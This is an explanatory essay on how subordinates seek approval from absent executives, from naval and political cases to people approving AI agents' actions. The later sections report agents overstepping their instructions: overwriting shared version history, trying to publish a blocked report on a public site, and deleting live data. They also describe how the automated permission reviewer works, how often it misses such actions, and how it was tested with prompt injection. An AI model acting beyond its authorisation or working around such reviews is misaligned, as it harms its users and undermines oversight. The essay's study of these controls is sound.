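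Failure to recognise the warning signs explains only part of this. *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (Shearer et al., 2012) studied a group of Australian hospitals that already had such a system. About 42% of patients who met its conditions did not get the required response, although most of the staff caring for them knew the conditions were met and were worried about the patient. The paper concludes that staff were following unwritten local rules, as Coppock said the Fitzgerald's crew did.

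### Which remedy fits which cause

These cases suggest five reasons why a subordinate may not call when he has orders to. He may not notice the problem, or he may be confident that he can handle it. He may fear looking weak, or remember how the executive reacted last time. Or the order may apply so often that he no longer takes it seriously. Another reminder to call probably won't fix all of these.

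Once he has noticed a problem, his choice is roughly a comparison. He calls if

*q*·*H* > *k*,

where *q* is his estimate of the chance that the call will prevent an accident, *H* is how bad the accident would be for him, and *k* is how unpleasant he expects the call to be. Confidence lowers *q*, while fear and bad memories raise *k*. A compulsory rule is meant to replace this comparison, but he goes back to making it if nobody enforces the rule.

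An order that applies too often also lowers *q*. Suppose an officer considers an accident 500 times as bad as an awkward call, so he calls when the chance of preventing one is above 1 in 500. Suppose also that one night in 100 brings a ship the captain could help him avoid. If the order covers 17 ships a night, the chance that any particular call matters is 1 in 1,700, and he doesn't call. If a narrower order covers three ships a night, including the dangerous one, the chance is 1 in 300, and he does. The narrower order therefore makes the captain more likely to hear about the dangerous ship. But the limit can also be too narrow. Coppock expected the ship she was plotting to pass 1,500 yards away, so a limit of 1,000 yards would not have required a call.

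Another remedy for too many calls is to group them. A mariner who had sailed in the same area wrote in a forum thread, *FITZGERALD Officer of the Deck Pleads Guilty At Court-Martial*, that he used to give his captain an overall picture of the traffic and update it when it changed appreciably. If even grouped calls would come every fifteen minutes, the captain should stay on the bridge or put a capable stand-in there. Likewise, if an AI agent's permission prompts would still come that often after grouping, the person overseeing it should monitor it directly or appoint a capable stand-in.

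Subordinates who don't notice a problem won't report it, so there needs to be an alarm that doesn't depend on them. According to The Maritime Executive, ordinary commercial radar can calculate how close every ship will pass. In principle, it could also sound a warning in the captain's cabin. But such an alarm would need accurate data, and the Fitzgerald's radar operators had failed to track the Crystal at 1:10. Sleep and training would also help.

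Confidence is harder to deal with, because "call when in doubt" has no effect on someone who feels no doubt. Measurable conditions for calling work better, as does giving a second person the right to call, such as the assistant who wanted the Fitzgerald to slow down. That person must not need permission from the officer he disagrees with.

A short list of mandatory calls is a good remedy for a subordinate's fear of looking weak, because a call that everyone has to make doesn't reflect on his ability. The form of the call can also help. The U.S. Naval Institute's *USS Fitzgerald, Big Ocean Gets Small, Collision at sea* (2017) describes a typical night report, in which the officer states where the other ship is, how close it will pass and what he intends to do. The captain then agrees or gives other instructions. This format lets the officer show that he has thought about the problem and gives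 the captain a definite plan to judge.

When an executive responds badly to a call, only she can repair the damage. She can thank people for calls that prove unnecessary and explain why she rejects a suggestion. She can also ask what the caller is most worried about, a question that might have led the El Faro mates to say what they really thought.

Some of these remedies conflict. A list reassures a nervous subordinate, but each added item produces more calls, and people will eventually ignore a long list as they did the 6,000-yard order. One way to keep the list short is to let subordinates take the cautious option without asking and require a call only when they want to continue towards the danger. El Faro's mates could then have turned south at 2 a.m. and told the captain afterwards. This would not have helped the fighter pilots over Washington, because either shooting or holding fire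 could have led to many deaths.

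## What silence means and who speaks for an absent executive

When an executive doesn't reply to a subordinate's request, the executive may agree and see no need to say so, may object but not have found time to answer, or may never have seen the message. A silence rule specifies in advance whether no reply by a deadline counts as yes or no.

In English contract law, silence does not normally count as acceptance. In a case from 1862, a man offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard nothing more. The nephew never replied, although he meant to sell and told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued the auctioneer and lost, because one person cannot force another to either reply or lose his horse. Governments and alliances, however, can require their own members to reply, and some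 have done so.

| Rule | Time allowed | Silence means | Who loses most from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill, Congress able to receive a veto | 10 days, not counting Sundays | Yes | A president who wanted to object |
| US bill, adjournment prevents its return | The same | No | The bill's supporters |
| NATO silence procedure | Set each time | Yes | An ally that misses the deadline |
| EU Services Directive | Set by each country | Yes, with exceptions | The authority and anyone the permit harms |
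| French administration before the 2013 reform | Four months, then two from 2000 | No, with exceptions | The applicant |
| French administration after the reform | Usually two months | Yes, with many exceptions | The authority and anyone the permit harms |

### Unsigned bills in the United States

*Veto Procedure*, from the House of Representatives manual House Practice, says the president has ten days to approve or disapprove a bill. If he returns it with objections, Congress can override him by a two-thirds vote in each house. If he does nothing, it becomes law as though he had signed it. The Heritage Foundation's *Pocket Veto* explains that the framers of the Constitution opposed any absolute veto, which a president would have had if he could kill a bill by ignoring it.

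If Congress has adjourned and he cannot return the bill, his silence kills it instead. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress has no chance to override it. The rule protects a president from a Congress that passes a bill and adjourns before he can object. The meaning of his silence depends on whether anyone is there to receive his answer. THOMAS, the Library of Congress's former website on legislation, cites a 1974 appeals court ruling, *Kennedy v. Sampson*. The court rejected a pocket veto made during a short break in a session, when the Senate had authorised an officer to receive the president's messages.

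An executive's silence can be deliberate or an oversight. Strand, in *What is the difference between a President allowing a bill to become law and a pocket veto*, describes a president deliberately letting a bipartisan housing bill take effect unsigned. According to Willoughby, in *The Constitutional Law Of The United States*, President James Monroe failed to deal with a bill in 1824 "by inadvertence", which raised the question of whether he could still sign it after Congress had adjourned. Today a president can, within the ten days allowed for acting on a bill. When a bill becomes law through silence, the Archivist of the United States writes on it that the president neither approved nor returned it, so that nobody later thinks he signed it.

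### NATO's silence procedure

NATO says it makes all its decisions by consensus, without formal votes. The secretary general or a committee chair can circulate a draft with a deadline. According to the National Defense University (2003), an American military college, the draft counts as approved unless a member objects in writing before then. An objection "breaks silence" and normally sends the draft back for more work. NATO does not usually name the objectors, though their positions may leak if the issue is contentious.

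The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that NATO can use the silence procedure for any decision that needs consensus, and gives the 1999 Kosovo war as an example. Greece was deeply uncomfortable with attacking Serbia, but knew that its allies wanted to and chose not to object. Its silence meant that it would let the others go ahead, which is weaker than agreement but was enough for NATO. A formal vote would have forced Greece to support the war publicly or block it.

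Governments sometimes object. In February 2003 France and Belgium, with German support, broke silence on a proposal to start planning Turkey's defence before the invasion of Iraq. Belgium and Germany gave way after six days, and the allies approved the planning in a committee that France did not sit on.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *NATO decision-making* (2024) uses case studies to argue that the procedure lets allies keep the consensus rule when they disagree, and that the rule pushes them towards diplomacy. *To Protect the Pledge* is more critical, arguing that the consensus rule limits the support members can give each other. Case studies can't show how often a government stayed silent because nobody had read the draft. That is probably rare, since every member keeps a delegation at headquarters whose job includes reading drafts. Silence from an executive with no such staff is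 much weaker evidence of consent.

### Tacit approval of permits in Europe

The European Union's 2006 Services Directive similarly treats a business's permit as granted if the authority does not answer the application within the period its country has set. The period starts only when the application is complete, and the authority may extend it once if it gives reasons before it ends. The authority must also acknowledge the application and state the deadline. Countries may make exceptions for overriding reasons of public interest, including the interests of third parties.

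By the early 2010s most member states had put tacit approval into a general law, but some of those laws had no effect until the rules for each trade changed too. Luxembourg excluded waste management and pollution control, among other fields. Denmark, France and Sweden had no general rule. The European Court of Auditors (2026) found that some countries had been late in applying the directive and that the European Commission had struggled to enforce the EU's rules on services. These findings cover those rules as a whole and do not show whether tacit approval made permits faster.

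France later went much further than the directive required. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à mettre l'administration au service des usagers* (2021), a committee report from the upper house of parliament, explains that from 1864 an authority's silence counted as a refusal. This gave applicants something to challenge in court, since the courts could not hear a complaint about a missing decision. It also meant that nobody gained a right that officials had not meant to grant. In 2013, parliament reversed the rule as part of President François Hollande's effort to simplify government, and two months of silence now normally means acceptance.

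The exceptions are broad. They cover complaints, most requests for money, disputes between an authority and its own staff, and any request for something other than a decision about an individual case. They also cover fields where tacit acceptance would conflict with treaties, national security, constitutional freedoms or public order. The government can add more exceptions by decree for reasons of "good administration", and can change the deadline. Some requests don't suit the rule because they need more than the simple approval that a building permit does. For compensation, for example, someone has to work out how much to pay.

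A lost file now benefits the applicant, who may gain a permit that officials properly refused to someone else. A tacit permit may also harm neighbours, because it leaves no document for them to find. A person whose right of way crosses the building site may not learn of the permit in time to appeal.

Evaluations of the reform mostly count procedures. A 2019 government report found that the number in which silence meant yes had risen from 303 to 1,148, or 38% of the total. Armand Desprairies, a legal scholar, counted 1,377 out of 3,009, or 46%. The counts could differ this much because nobody had a full list. Even judges disagreed about which rule applied. When officials failed to answer a request from the "thousand cows" dairy farm, a court in Amiens held that silence had meant yes, and two higher courts held that it had meant no. A business owner without a lawyer has little chance of knowing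 which rule applies. Neither count shows how often a deadline passed without an answer, or whether the resulting permits did harm.

Parliament has since tried to help third parties. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026), the text it passed in April, gave authorities 15 days to publish certain requests that could be granted by default if they did not reply, and 15 days to certify a tacit acceptance when the applicant asks. The Constitutional Council struck out 23 of the text's 84 articles before it became law. According to CNGTC's *Loi de simplification de la vie économique*, one surviving article creates a council to assess how new laws would affect businesses. If this new council does not respond within five weeks, its opinion counts as favourable. This stops the council from delaying legislation, but it also lets ministers cite a favourable opinion that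 nobody on the council formed.

### When yes is the better default

As before, let *p* be the share of requests that would do harm and *H* the average harm. Let *G* be the average loss when a harmless request goes nowhere. If these figures also hold for requests that nobody answers, silence should mean yes when

(1 − *p*)·*G* > *p*·*H*.

Suppose one request in 20 is harmful, blocking a harmless request costs $200, and approving a harmful one does $2,000 of damage. Treating silence as no then costs an average of $190 per unanswered request, while treating it as yes costs $100, so yes is the better default. If the damage is $10,000, yes costs $500 and no is better. But if the executive can later undo four-fifths of that damage, the average cost of yes falls back to $100.

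An overloaded executive makes a yes rule riskier. In the queue described earlier, a reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and receives λ. The share still unanswered after *t* hours is

*e*^(−(μ − λ)·*t*).

If an executive can answer 20 requests an hour and each has a one-hour deadline, almost none go unanswered when ten arrive each hour. At 18 an hour, 14% go unanswered, and at 19.5 an hour, 61% do. If silence means yes, most requests at that highest rate would pass without a decision. A subordinate who wants a doubtful request to pass can send it when she is busiest, or send enough other requests to make her busy. So *p* may rise once people know the rule.

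Treating silence as a no also has a weakness. An executive can refuse requests without giving a reason or taking responsibility, just by not opening her mail. Applicants in France at least gained a right to go to court, which most employees lack.

### Woodrow Wilson's illness

Silence rules cover only the decisions someone thought to include, but an executive's absence affects many other decisions. On October 2, 1919, a stroke paralysed President Woodrow Wilson's left side. His wife Edith, his doctor Cary Grayson and his secretary Joseph Tumulty hid how ill he was. For months, few other people saw him, and anyone who needed a decision had to go through Edith.

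Edith Wilson wrote in *My Memoir* (1939) that she never made a decision on public affairs, and that she decided only "what was important and what was not" and when to raise it with her husband. Even by her own account, she had considerable power, because he could not decide a matter he had not heard about. Officials often received his answers as notes in her handwriting and had no way to tell whether she had reported his wishes faithfully.

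Under the ten-day rule, 28 bills by the usual count became law without Wilson's signature before the session of Congress ended in November. But a veto required somebody to act. Late in October the White House sent Congress a message vetoing the Volstead Act, which put the prohibition of alcohol into effect. Tumulty drafted the message, and historians doubt that Wilson had much to do with it. Congress overrode the veto within about a day, so the act became law anyway.

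Appointments had no such default, because a post stayed empty until the president nominated someone. Vacancies built up, especially in diplomatic posts. Early in 1920 Edith Wilson invited the agriculture secretary, David Houston, to the White House and told him the president wanted him to run the Treasury. He accepted on her word. Britain's special ambassador, Viscount Grey, waited for months and went home without seeing Wilson.

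The Constitution let the vice president take over if the president was unable to serve, but it did not say who should judge this. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, raised the matter within days. Grayson and Tumulty refused to declare Wilson unfit, and Vice President Thomas Marshall would not press a claim to the office. Lansing called cabinet meetings to keep the government working, and Wilson made him resign for it in February 1920. Two senators visited Wilson's sickroom in December, officially to discuss Mexico. They found him able to hold a conversation, and the rumours died down. Their visit was good evidence that he could talk sensibly that afternoon, but not that he was making the decisions that reached the cabinet in his name.

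### President Biya's delegation of signature

Edith Wilson had no written authority, but in February 2019 President Paul Biya of Cameroon signed a decree giving Ferdinand Ngoh Ngoh, the secretary general of his office, a permanent delegation of signature. Under administrative law in the French tradition, a delegation of signature lets a named person sign for the executive, who keeps the right to decide and remains responsible. A delegation of power instead moves the right to decide to another post, and the executive cannot use it until he takes it back.

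The decree settles whether Ngoh Ngoh may sign, but not whether Biya knows about a particular letter. Senior officials in Cameroon often write that they are passing on the president's "very high instructions", and a minister who receives such a letter can hardly demand to hear them from Biya himself.

Biya was 85 when he signed the decree, and he has spent long periods abroad. After a summit in Beijing in September 2024, he disappeared from public view for about six weeks, and rumours spread that he had died. His government said he was well, and the interior minister banned the media from discussing his health. He flew home on October 21. His critics argue that nobody outside a small circle can tell who governs during such absences, while officials maintain that he does. His return disproved the rumour of his death but did not settle who governs during his absences, and the ban made that harder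 to check.

### The dispute over Biden's autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. American presidents have used autopens for decades, mostly for letters. In 2025 a dispute began over documents, especially pardons, that carried President Joe Biden's autopen signature.

In March his successor, Donald Trump, declared some of the pardons void and said Biden had known nothing about them. In June Trump ordered an investigation into whether aides had used the autopen to hide Biden's mental decline and exercise his powers themselves. Biden replied that he had made the decisions. He told *The New York Times* in July that he had approved the pardons orally and that aides had used the autopen because there were so many.

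Biden's defenders relied on emails in which aides recorded what he had decided at meetings. In one, sent late on January 19, 2025, his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, approved the use of the autopen for a final group of pardons. According to the newspaper's account of the emails, Biden had approved the criteria for commutations that covered large groups of prisoners, but not each name.

Republicans on the House Oversight Committee relied on gaps in the same kind of record. In October 2025 they reported that aides had often relayed approvals second-hand, with no confirmation from Biden himself. They argued that acts without a proper record of his approval were void. His doctor and two of his aides had refused to answer questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. Democrats on the committee replied that the witnesses who did testify had described Biden making his own decisions,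 and that the inquiry had found no act taken without his approval.

More emails appeared the following year. In *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, Schemmel (2026) reported for Fox News that Justice Department officials had struggled to interpret and correct grants that had not gone through the department's pardon office. This is evidence of hasty preparation, but it doesn't settle who decided, because a president can make a decision himself and still have it badly written up.

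The law on presidents' use of the autopen is clearer than the facts about who made a given decision. A Justice Department opinion from 2005 concluded that a president may sign a bill by having a subordinate affix his signature, including by autopen, but may not delegate the decision to sign. Barack Obama first signed a bill this way in 2011, while he was in France. The Constitution prescribes no form for a pardon, and a federal appeals court observed in 2024 that it does not require a pardon to be in writing. Using an autopen therefore does not by itself make a pardon invalid. That argument would not protect a pardon that aides had granted without the president's decision, but someone would have to prove that he had not made it.

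In December 2025 Trump declared void every document Biden had signed by autopen. The signature matters mainly for pardons, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders for any reason but has no recognised power to cancel a validly granted pardon. In June, Green (2026) acknowledged in *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?*, an opinion article attacking the pardons, that no court had decided the matter and that none of the people released had gone back to prison.

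### Signatures on foreclosure affidavits

A signature can also be meaningless even when the right person wrote it. In many American states, a lender that wants to take a borrower's home through the courts files an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The signer swears that they know the facts personally, and a judge may rely on the affidavit without hearing a witness.

In 2010 lawyers for homeowners published the testimony of Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage. He said he signed up to about 10,000 documents a month and did not check most of what they contained. At that rate, he had about one minute for each document in a month of 21 eight-hour working days. He also signed without a notary present, although the documents stated a notary had watched him. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large lenders soon stopped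 foreclosures to review their own paperwork.

At another company, DocX, several employees signed mortgage transfers with a colleague's name, "Linda Green", reportedly because it was short and easy to spell. A handwriting expert could have shown that different people wrote those signatures, but would have found nothing wrong with Stephan's.

The lenders argued that the mistakes were technical because most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. Most probably had, but the courts required affidavits to find the exceptions, and a person who signs an affidavit every minute cannot find them. In 2012 five large lenders agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, covering this and other abuses. The practice had spread because each signature let a case proceed, and nobody compared the number of signatures with the hours in a day. A similar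 comparison could reveal when people approve an AI agent's permission prompts out of habit.

### What makes silence or a proxy trustworthy

A manufacturer could safely use a silence rule for small purchases. Suppose a manager may order a spare part for up to £5,000 if the director has opened his request and does not object within two working days, which gives her time to respond while she is at work. The two days start when she opens the request, because silence about a message she hasn't read is no evidence of consent. If the manager gets an automatic reply that she is on holiday, the two days don't start and the request goes to her deputy. If she misses the deadline, the firm can still return the part within 30 days. The firm records the order as "no objection received" instead of "approved", as the Archivist does with an unsigned bill, so auditors can later see how many purchases went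 ahead without explicit approval.

The same rule would be reckless for selling a factory, which the firm could not easily buy back. Keeping the list of acts short also keeps requests few enough for the director to read. If more than a few reach the deadline unanswered, the firm should shorten the list or appoint another reviewer. Extending the deadline will not help for long if requests keep arriving faster than she can handle them.

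An organization needs different safeguards when someone speaks for the executive. She should grant him this authority in writing while she is well, listing what he may communicate or sign, and people who receive his messages should be able to read the grant. There should also be a record, made at the time, of what he asked her, what she answered and who else was present. A summary he writes alone is weaker because it depends on the honesty of the person it is supposed to check. If she approves criteria for a group of cases, the record should include the criteria and name whoever applied them.

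The third safeguard is a way to check with the executive without going through the proxy. Nobody needs to check every decision. If one in ten of the decisions he reports is not hers, and a colleague asks her directly about 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The colleague should ask her what she decided and why, because a tired or ill person may agree to anything read out to her. If she is too ill to answer, the proxy has no decisions of hers to report, and the organization needs a stand-in who can lawfully make his own decisions.

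## How people approve the actions of AI agents today

Jeffrey Stephan had about a minute for each affidavit he signed. A person who supervises an AI agent may have only a few seconds for each request, because hundreds can arrive in a day. The companies that make agents can record every request and answer, so there is now better data on how people approve agents' actions than on how most executives approve their subordinates' work. Much of it comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and edits software on its user's computer.

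### How an agent asks, and what happens while it waits

Claude Code consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model cannot act on the computer directly. It proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder, and the program decides whether to carry it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that match a rule the user wrote earlier, which works like a delegation limit. Under the original settings, the program turned almost everything else into a permission prompt, which showed the user the command and asked for a yes or no. The user could also tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind.

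The command does not run until she answers, and the model usually waits too, because its next step depends on the result. If she approves, the program runs the command and passes the output back to the model. If she refuses, the program tells the model, which can propose something else. This works well only while she is at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task under these settings and walk away. If a user goes to lunch for an hour and the agent reaches a prompt after one minute, it does only one minute of work in that hour.

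With asynchronous approval, the reviewer does not have to be there when the request arrives. The program saves the request and sends it to her, perhaps as a message on her phone, and the agent waits or works on something that does not depend on her answer. Since she has not been watching, the request has to include what the command would do and why the agent needs it. The facts may also change before she replies. Suppose an agent asks at 6 p.m. whether it may delete a test database that nobody is using, and she agrees at 9 the next morning. If a colleague started using the database at 8, she has approved a deletion she would have refused had she known, so the program should check that the database is still unused before deleting it. Requests also queue, and waits grow steeply once the reviewer has little spare time.

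### What users approve and what they refuse

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026), the source of most of the figures below, reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article put the share at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that people are rubber-stamping. Most prompts concern routine commands, and if 97% of them were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%.

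Users were much more critical when the agent presented a plan before starting work, and rejected 39% of plans. Users see a plan once and it covers many actions, so reading it carefully is more worthwhile than carefully reading a prompt about a single command. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A user may prefer another design, whereas few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Users seem to have more real authority over plans than over individual commands by Aghion and Tirole's measure, which is how often the executive overrules people.

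Many users had also set the program to ask for approval less often. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% figure excludes all the actions that these users were never asked to approve.

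### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, a separate AI model that can allow or block an action in the user's place, on the same commands.

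| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Together they caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding the human check to the automated one would have raised the share caught by only about 0.6 percentage points.

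The testers did worst on the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, where a second check would have been most useful. They stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses, but they caught six. Some commands were probably hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

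The earlier formula, *p*·*r*·*H*, gives the value of these checks. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 would do $1,000 of damage. The testers' check is worth 13.6 cents per prompt, while ten seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour costs about 17 cents. If the automated reviewer has already checked the prompt, the testers' check is worth only about half a cent, and the average harm would have to reach roughly $29,000 to justify the cost of those ten seconds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense on these numbers, especially if they read more carefully than the testers did.

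Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline resembles the Fitzgerald crew's treatment of the 6,000-yard order. However, fatigue may not explain all of it. Testers who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may make up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous command late.

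These testers may have been more careless than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, which it wanted to make the default. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. To judge the reviewer fairly, we also need to know how often it blocks harmless actions.

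### How the automated reviewer works

In Claude Code's "auto mode", the reviewer checks actions that could do real damage before the program runs them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer that an action was safe. The Canadian employer that let its clerk Cook answer questions about his own platinum orders had no such protection. The reviewer also does not see the web pages and files the agent has read, since these may contain an attacker's hidden instructions (prompt injection). A separate check looks for such instructions and warns the agent.

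The review starts with a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the check blocks an action, the model goes over the same information again and reasons at greater length. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to take a dangerous action that went beyond its instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
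|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage therefore prevents most mistaken refusals but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The estimate rests on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, largely because the reviewer does not check some file edits.

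In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. In October 2026, OpenAI likewise described agents that read routine instructions as wider permission than people meant to give. The reviewer has to decide within seconds what a short message was meant to cover.

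When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the program tells the agent to find a safer method and not to get around the block. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the program asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user can answer where the agent is running, the program ends the run. The reviewer therefore handles routine approvals in the user's place, but an absent user's silence never counts as approval of a blocked action.

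### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode. All the sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from users who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

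We can't work out how common serious harm is in each mode from flagged sessions alone, so this is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

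Outside testers have also attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to improve the reviewer, and the share of these attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection 720 times against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and every attempt failed. But even without the extra safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so nearly all of the protection in that test came from the models.

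Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. All the figures above come from Claude Code, so they may not apply to an agent that handles email or books travel, whose mistakes are often harder to undo than a file edit. Anthropic's own staff seem to trust auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that two of them told him almost everyone at the company uses it.

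OpenAI has a similar system called Auto-review for Codex, its programming agent. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes it as a separate agent that gives the final approval for actions beyond Codex's limits. OpenAI also uses Auto-review for long-running agents inside the company.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

A user can also let the agent work without approval and stop it when something looks wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people do this, based on millions of interactions with its models, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

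New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But Blockchain News reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

These results are consistent, because users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing and seldom need to interrupt, while users who have stopped approving each action must interrupt to change anything. Experienced users may also be better at noticing mistakes, but the interruption rate does not measure how many they miss. The study also does not show that experience changes people, because those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring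 AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting they dislike.

The agent can also stop on its own. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, though the ratio may be lower for simple tasks. That is encouraging after the cases in which human subordinates failed to call. But the count leaves out the times when the agent should have asked and didn't, which is the kind of failure that mattered on the Fitzgerald.

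### What people do during short waits

A user can interrupt only if she is paying attention. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who waits less than a minute can easily get distracted but will find it hard to start other work.

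In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow, and one participant said of an agent whose work they could not evaluate, "I basically trust it". Eleven said they switched to other work while they waited, and some then stayed away longer than they intended.

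The researchers next observed 16 people using agents to make short videos or simple web tools. The median wait was about 75 seconds. With an ordinary interface, participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time elsewhere. A permission prompt that appeared during that time would have gone unanswered until they came back.

Each participant also did a task with a side panel that listed choices the agent had made without instructions and offered ideas to explore. With the panel, they left during only 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time elsewhere. Some noticed decisions they had failed to specify and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. The panel also increased their mental workload, particularly when its suggestions ran too far ahead of the agent's work. All participants came from one large technology company and knew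 researchers were watching, so people may leave more often on an ordinary working day. The study did not measure whether those who stayed stopped more harmful actions.

### Reviewing an AI system's work afterwards

When an agent works for hours, a person may be able to review only a record of what it did. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, call this asynchronous oversight. They distinguish it from synchronous oversight, in which a person watches in real time and can step in immediately, and anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits before the system acts. They argue that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

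One study followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each week the tutors had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations and comment on its behaviour. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If every tutor reviewed five different conversations a week for 12 weeks, they would cover 480, or about 19%. Nobody could have watched them all live, but reviewing them afterwards allowed some human oversight.

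The tutors found the work repetitive, "boring" and "tedious". They could not tell whether their comments made any difference, and for most of the course the comments made none. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality first, and the team used them to change the assistant's instructions only once, in the ninth week. The tutors therefore had little authority. They learned what the assistant had done, but they could not undo an answer a student had already read, and they could seldom change the next one.

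Nobody had settled what counted as a good answer, either. One tutor noticed objecting to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. More practice would not have fixed this, because somebody in charge of the course had to decide how the assistant should behave.

After two months the researchers added features to the tutors' software. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. These made the work more stimulating and sociable, but the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Reviewers who pick the conversations that interest them may also miss errors in the dull ones, so an organization would still want them to read some chosen at random.

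Eight people are too few for reliable statistics, and the study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. The assistant only answered questions, while an agent that spends money or deletes files can do damage that a weekly review would find too late. But the agent's reviewers would probably get bored too, and would have even more to read.

### Written scopes

OpenAI has tried to define in writing, before an agent starts work, what the agent may do. Its Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added rules on an agent's "scope of autonomy" to the Model Spec in September 2025.

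OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) requires the user and the agent to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files), and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. Every such scope of work must also have a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must follow the same limits and any later order to stop.

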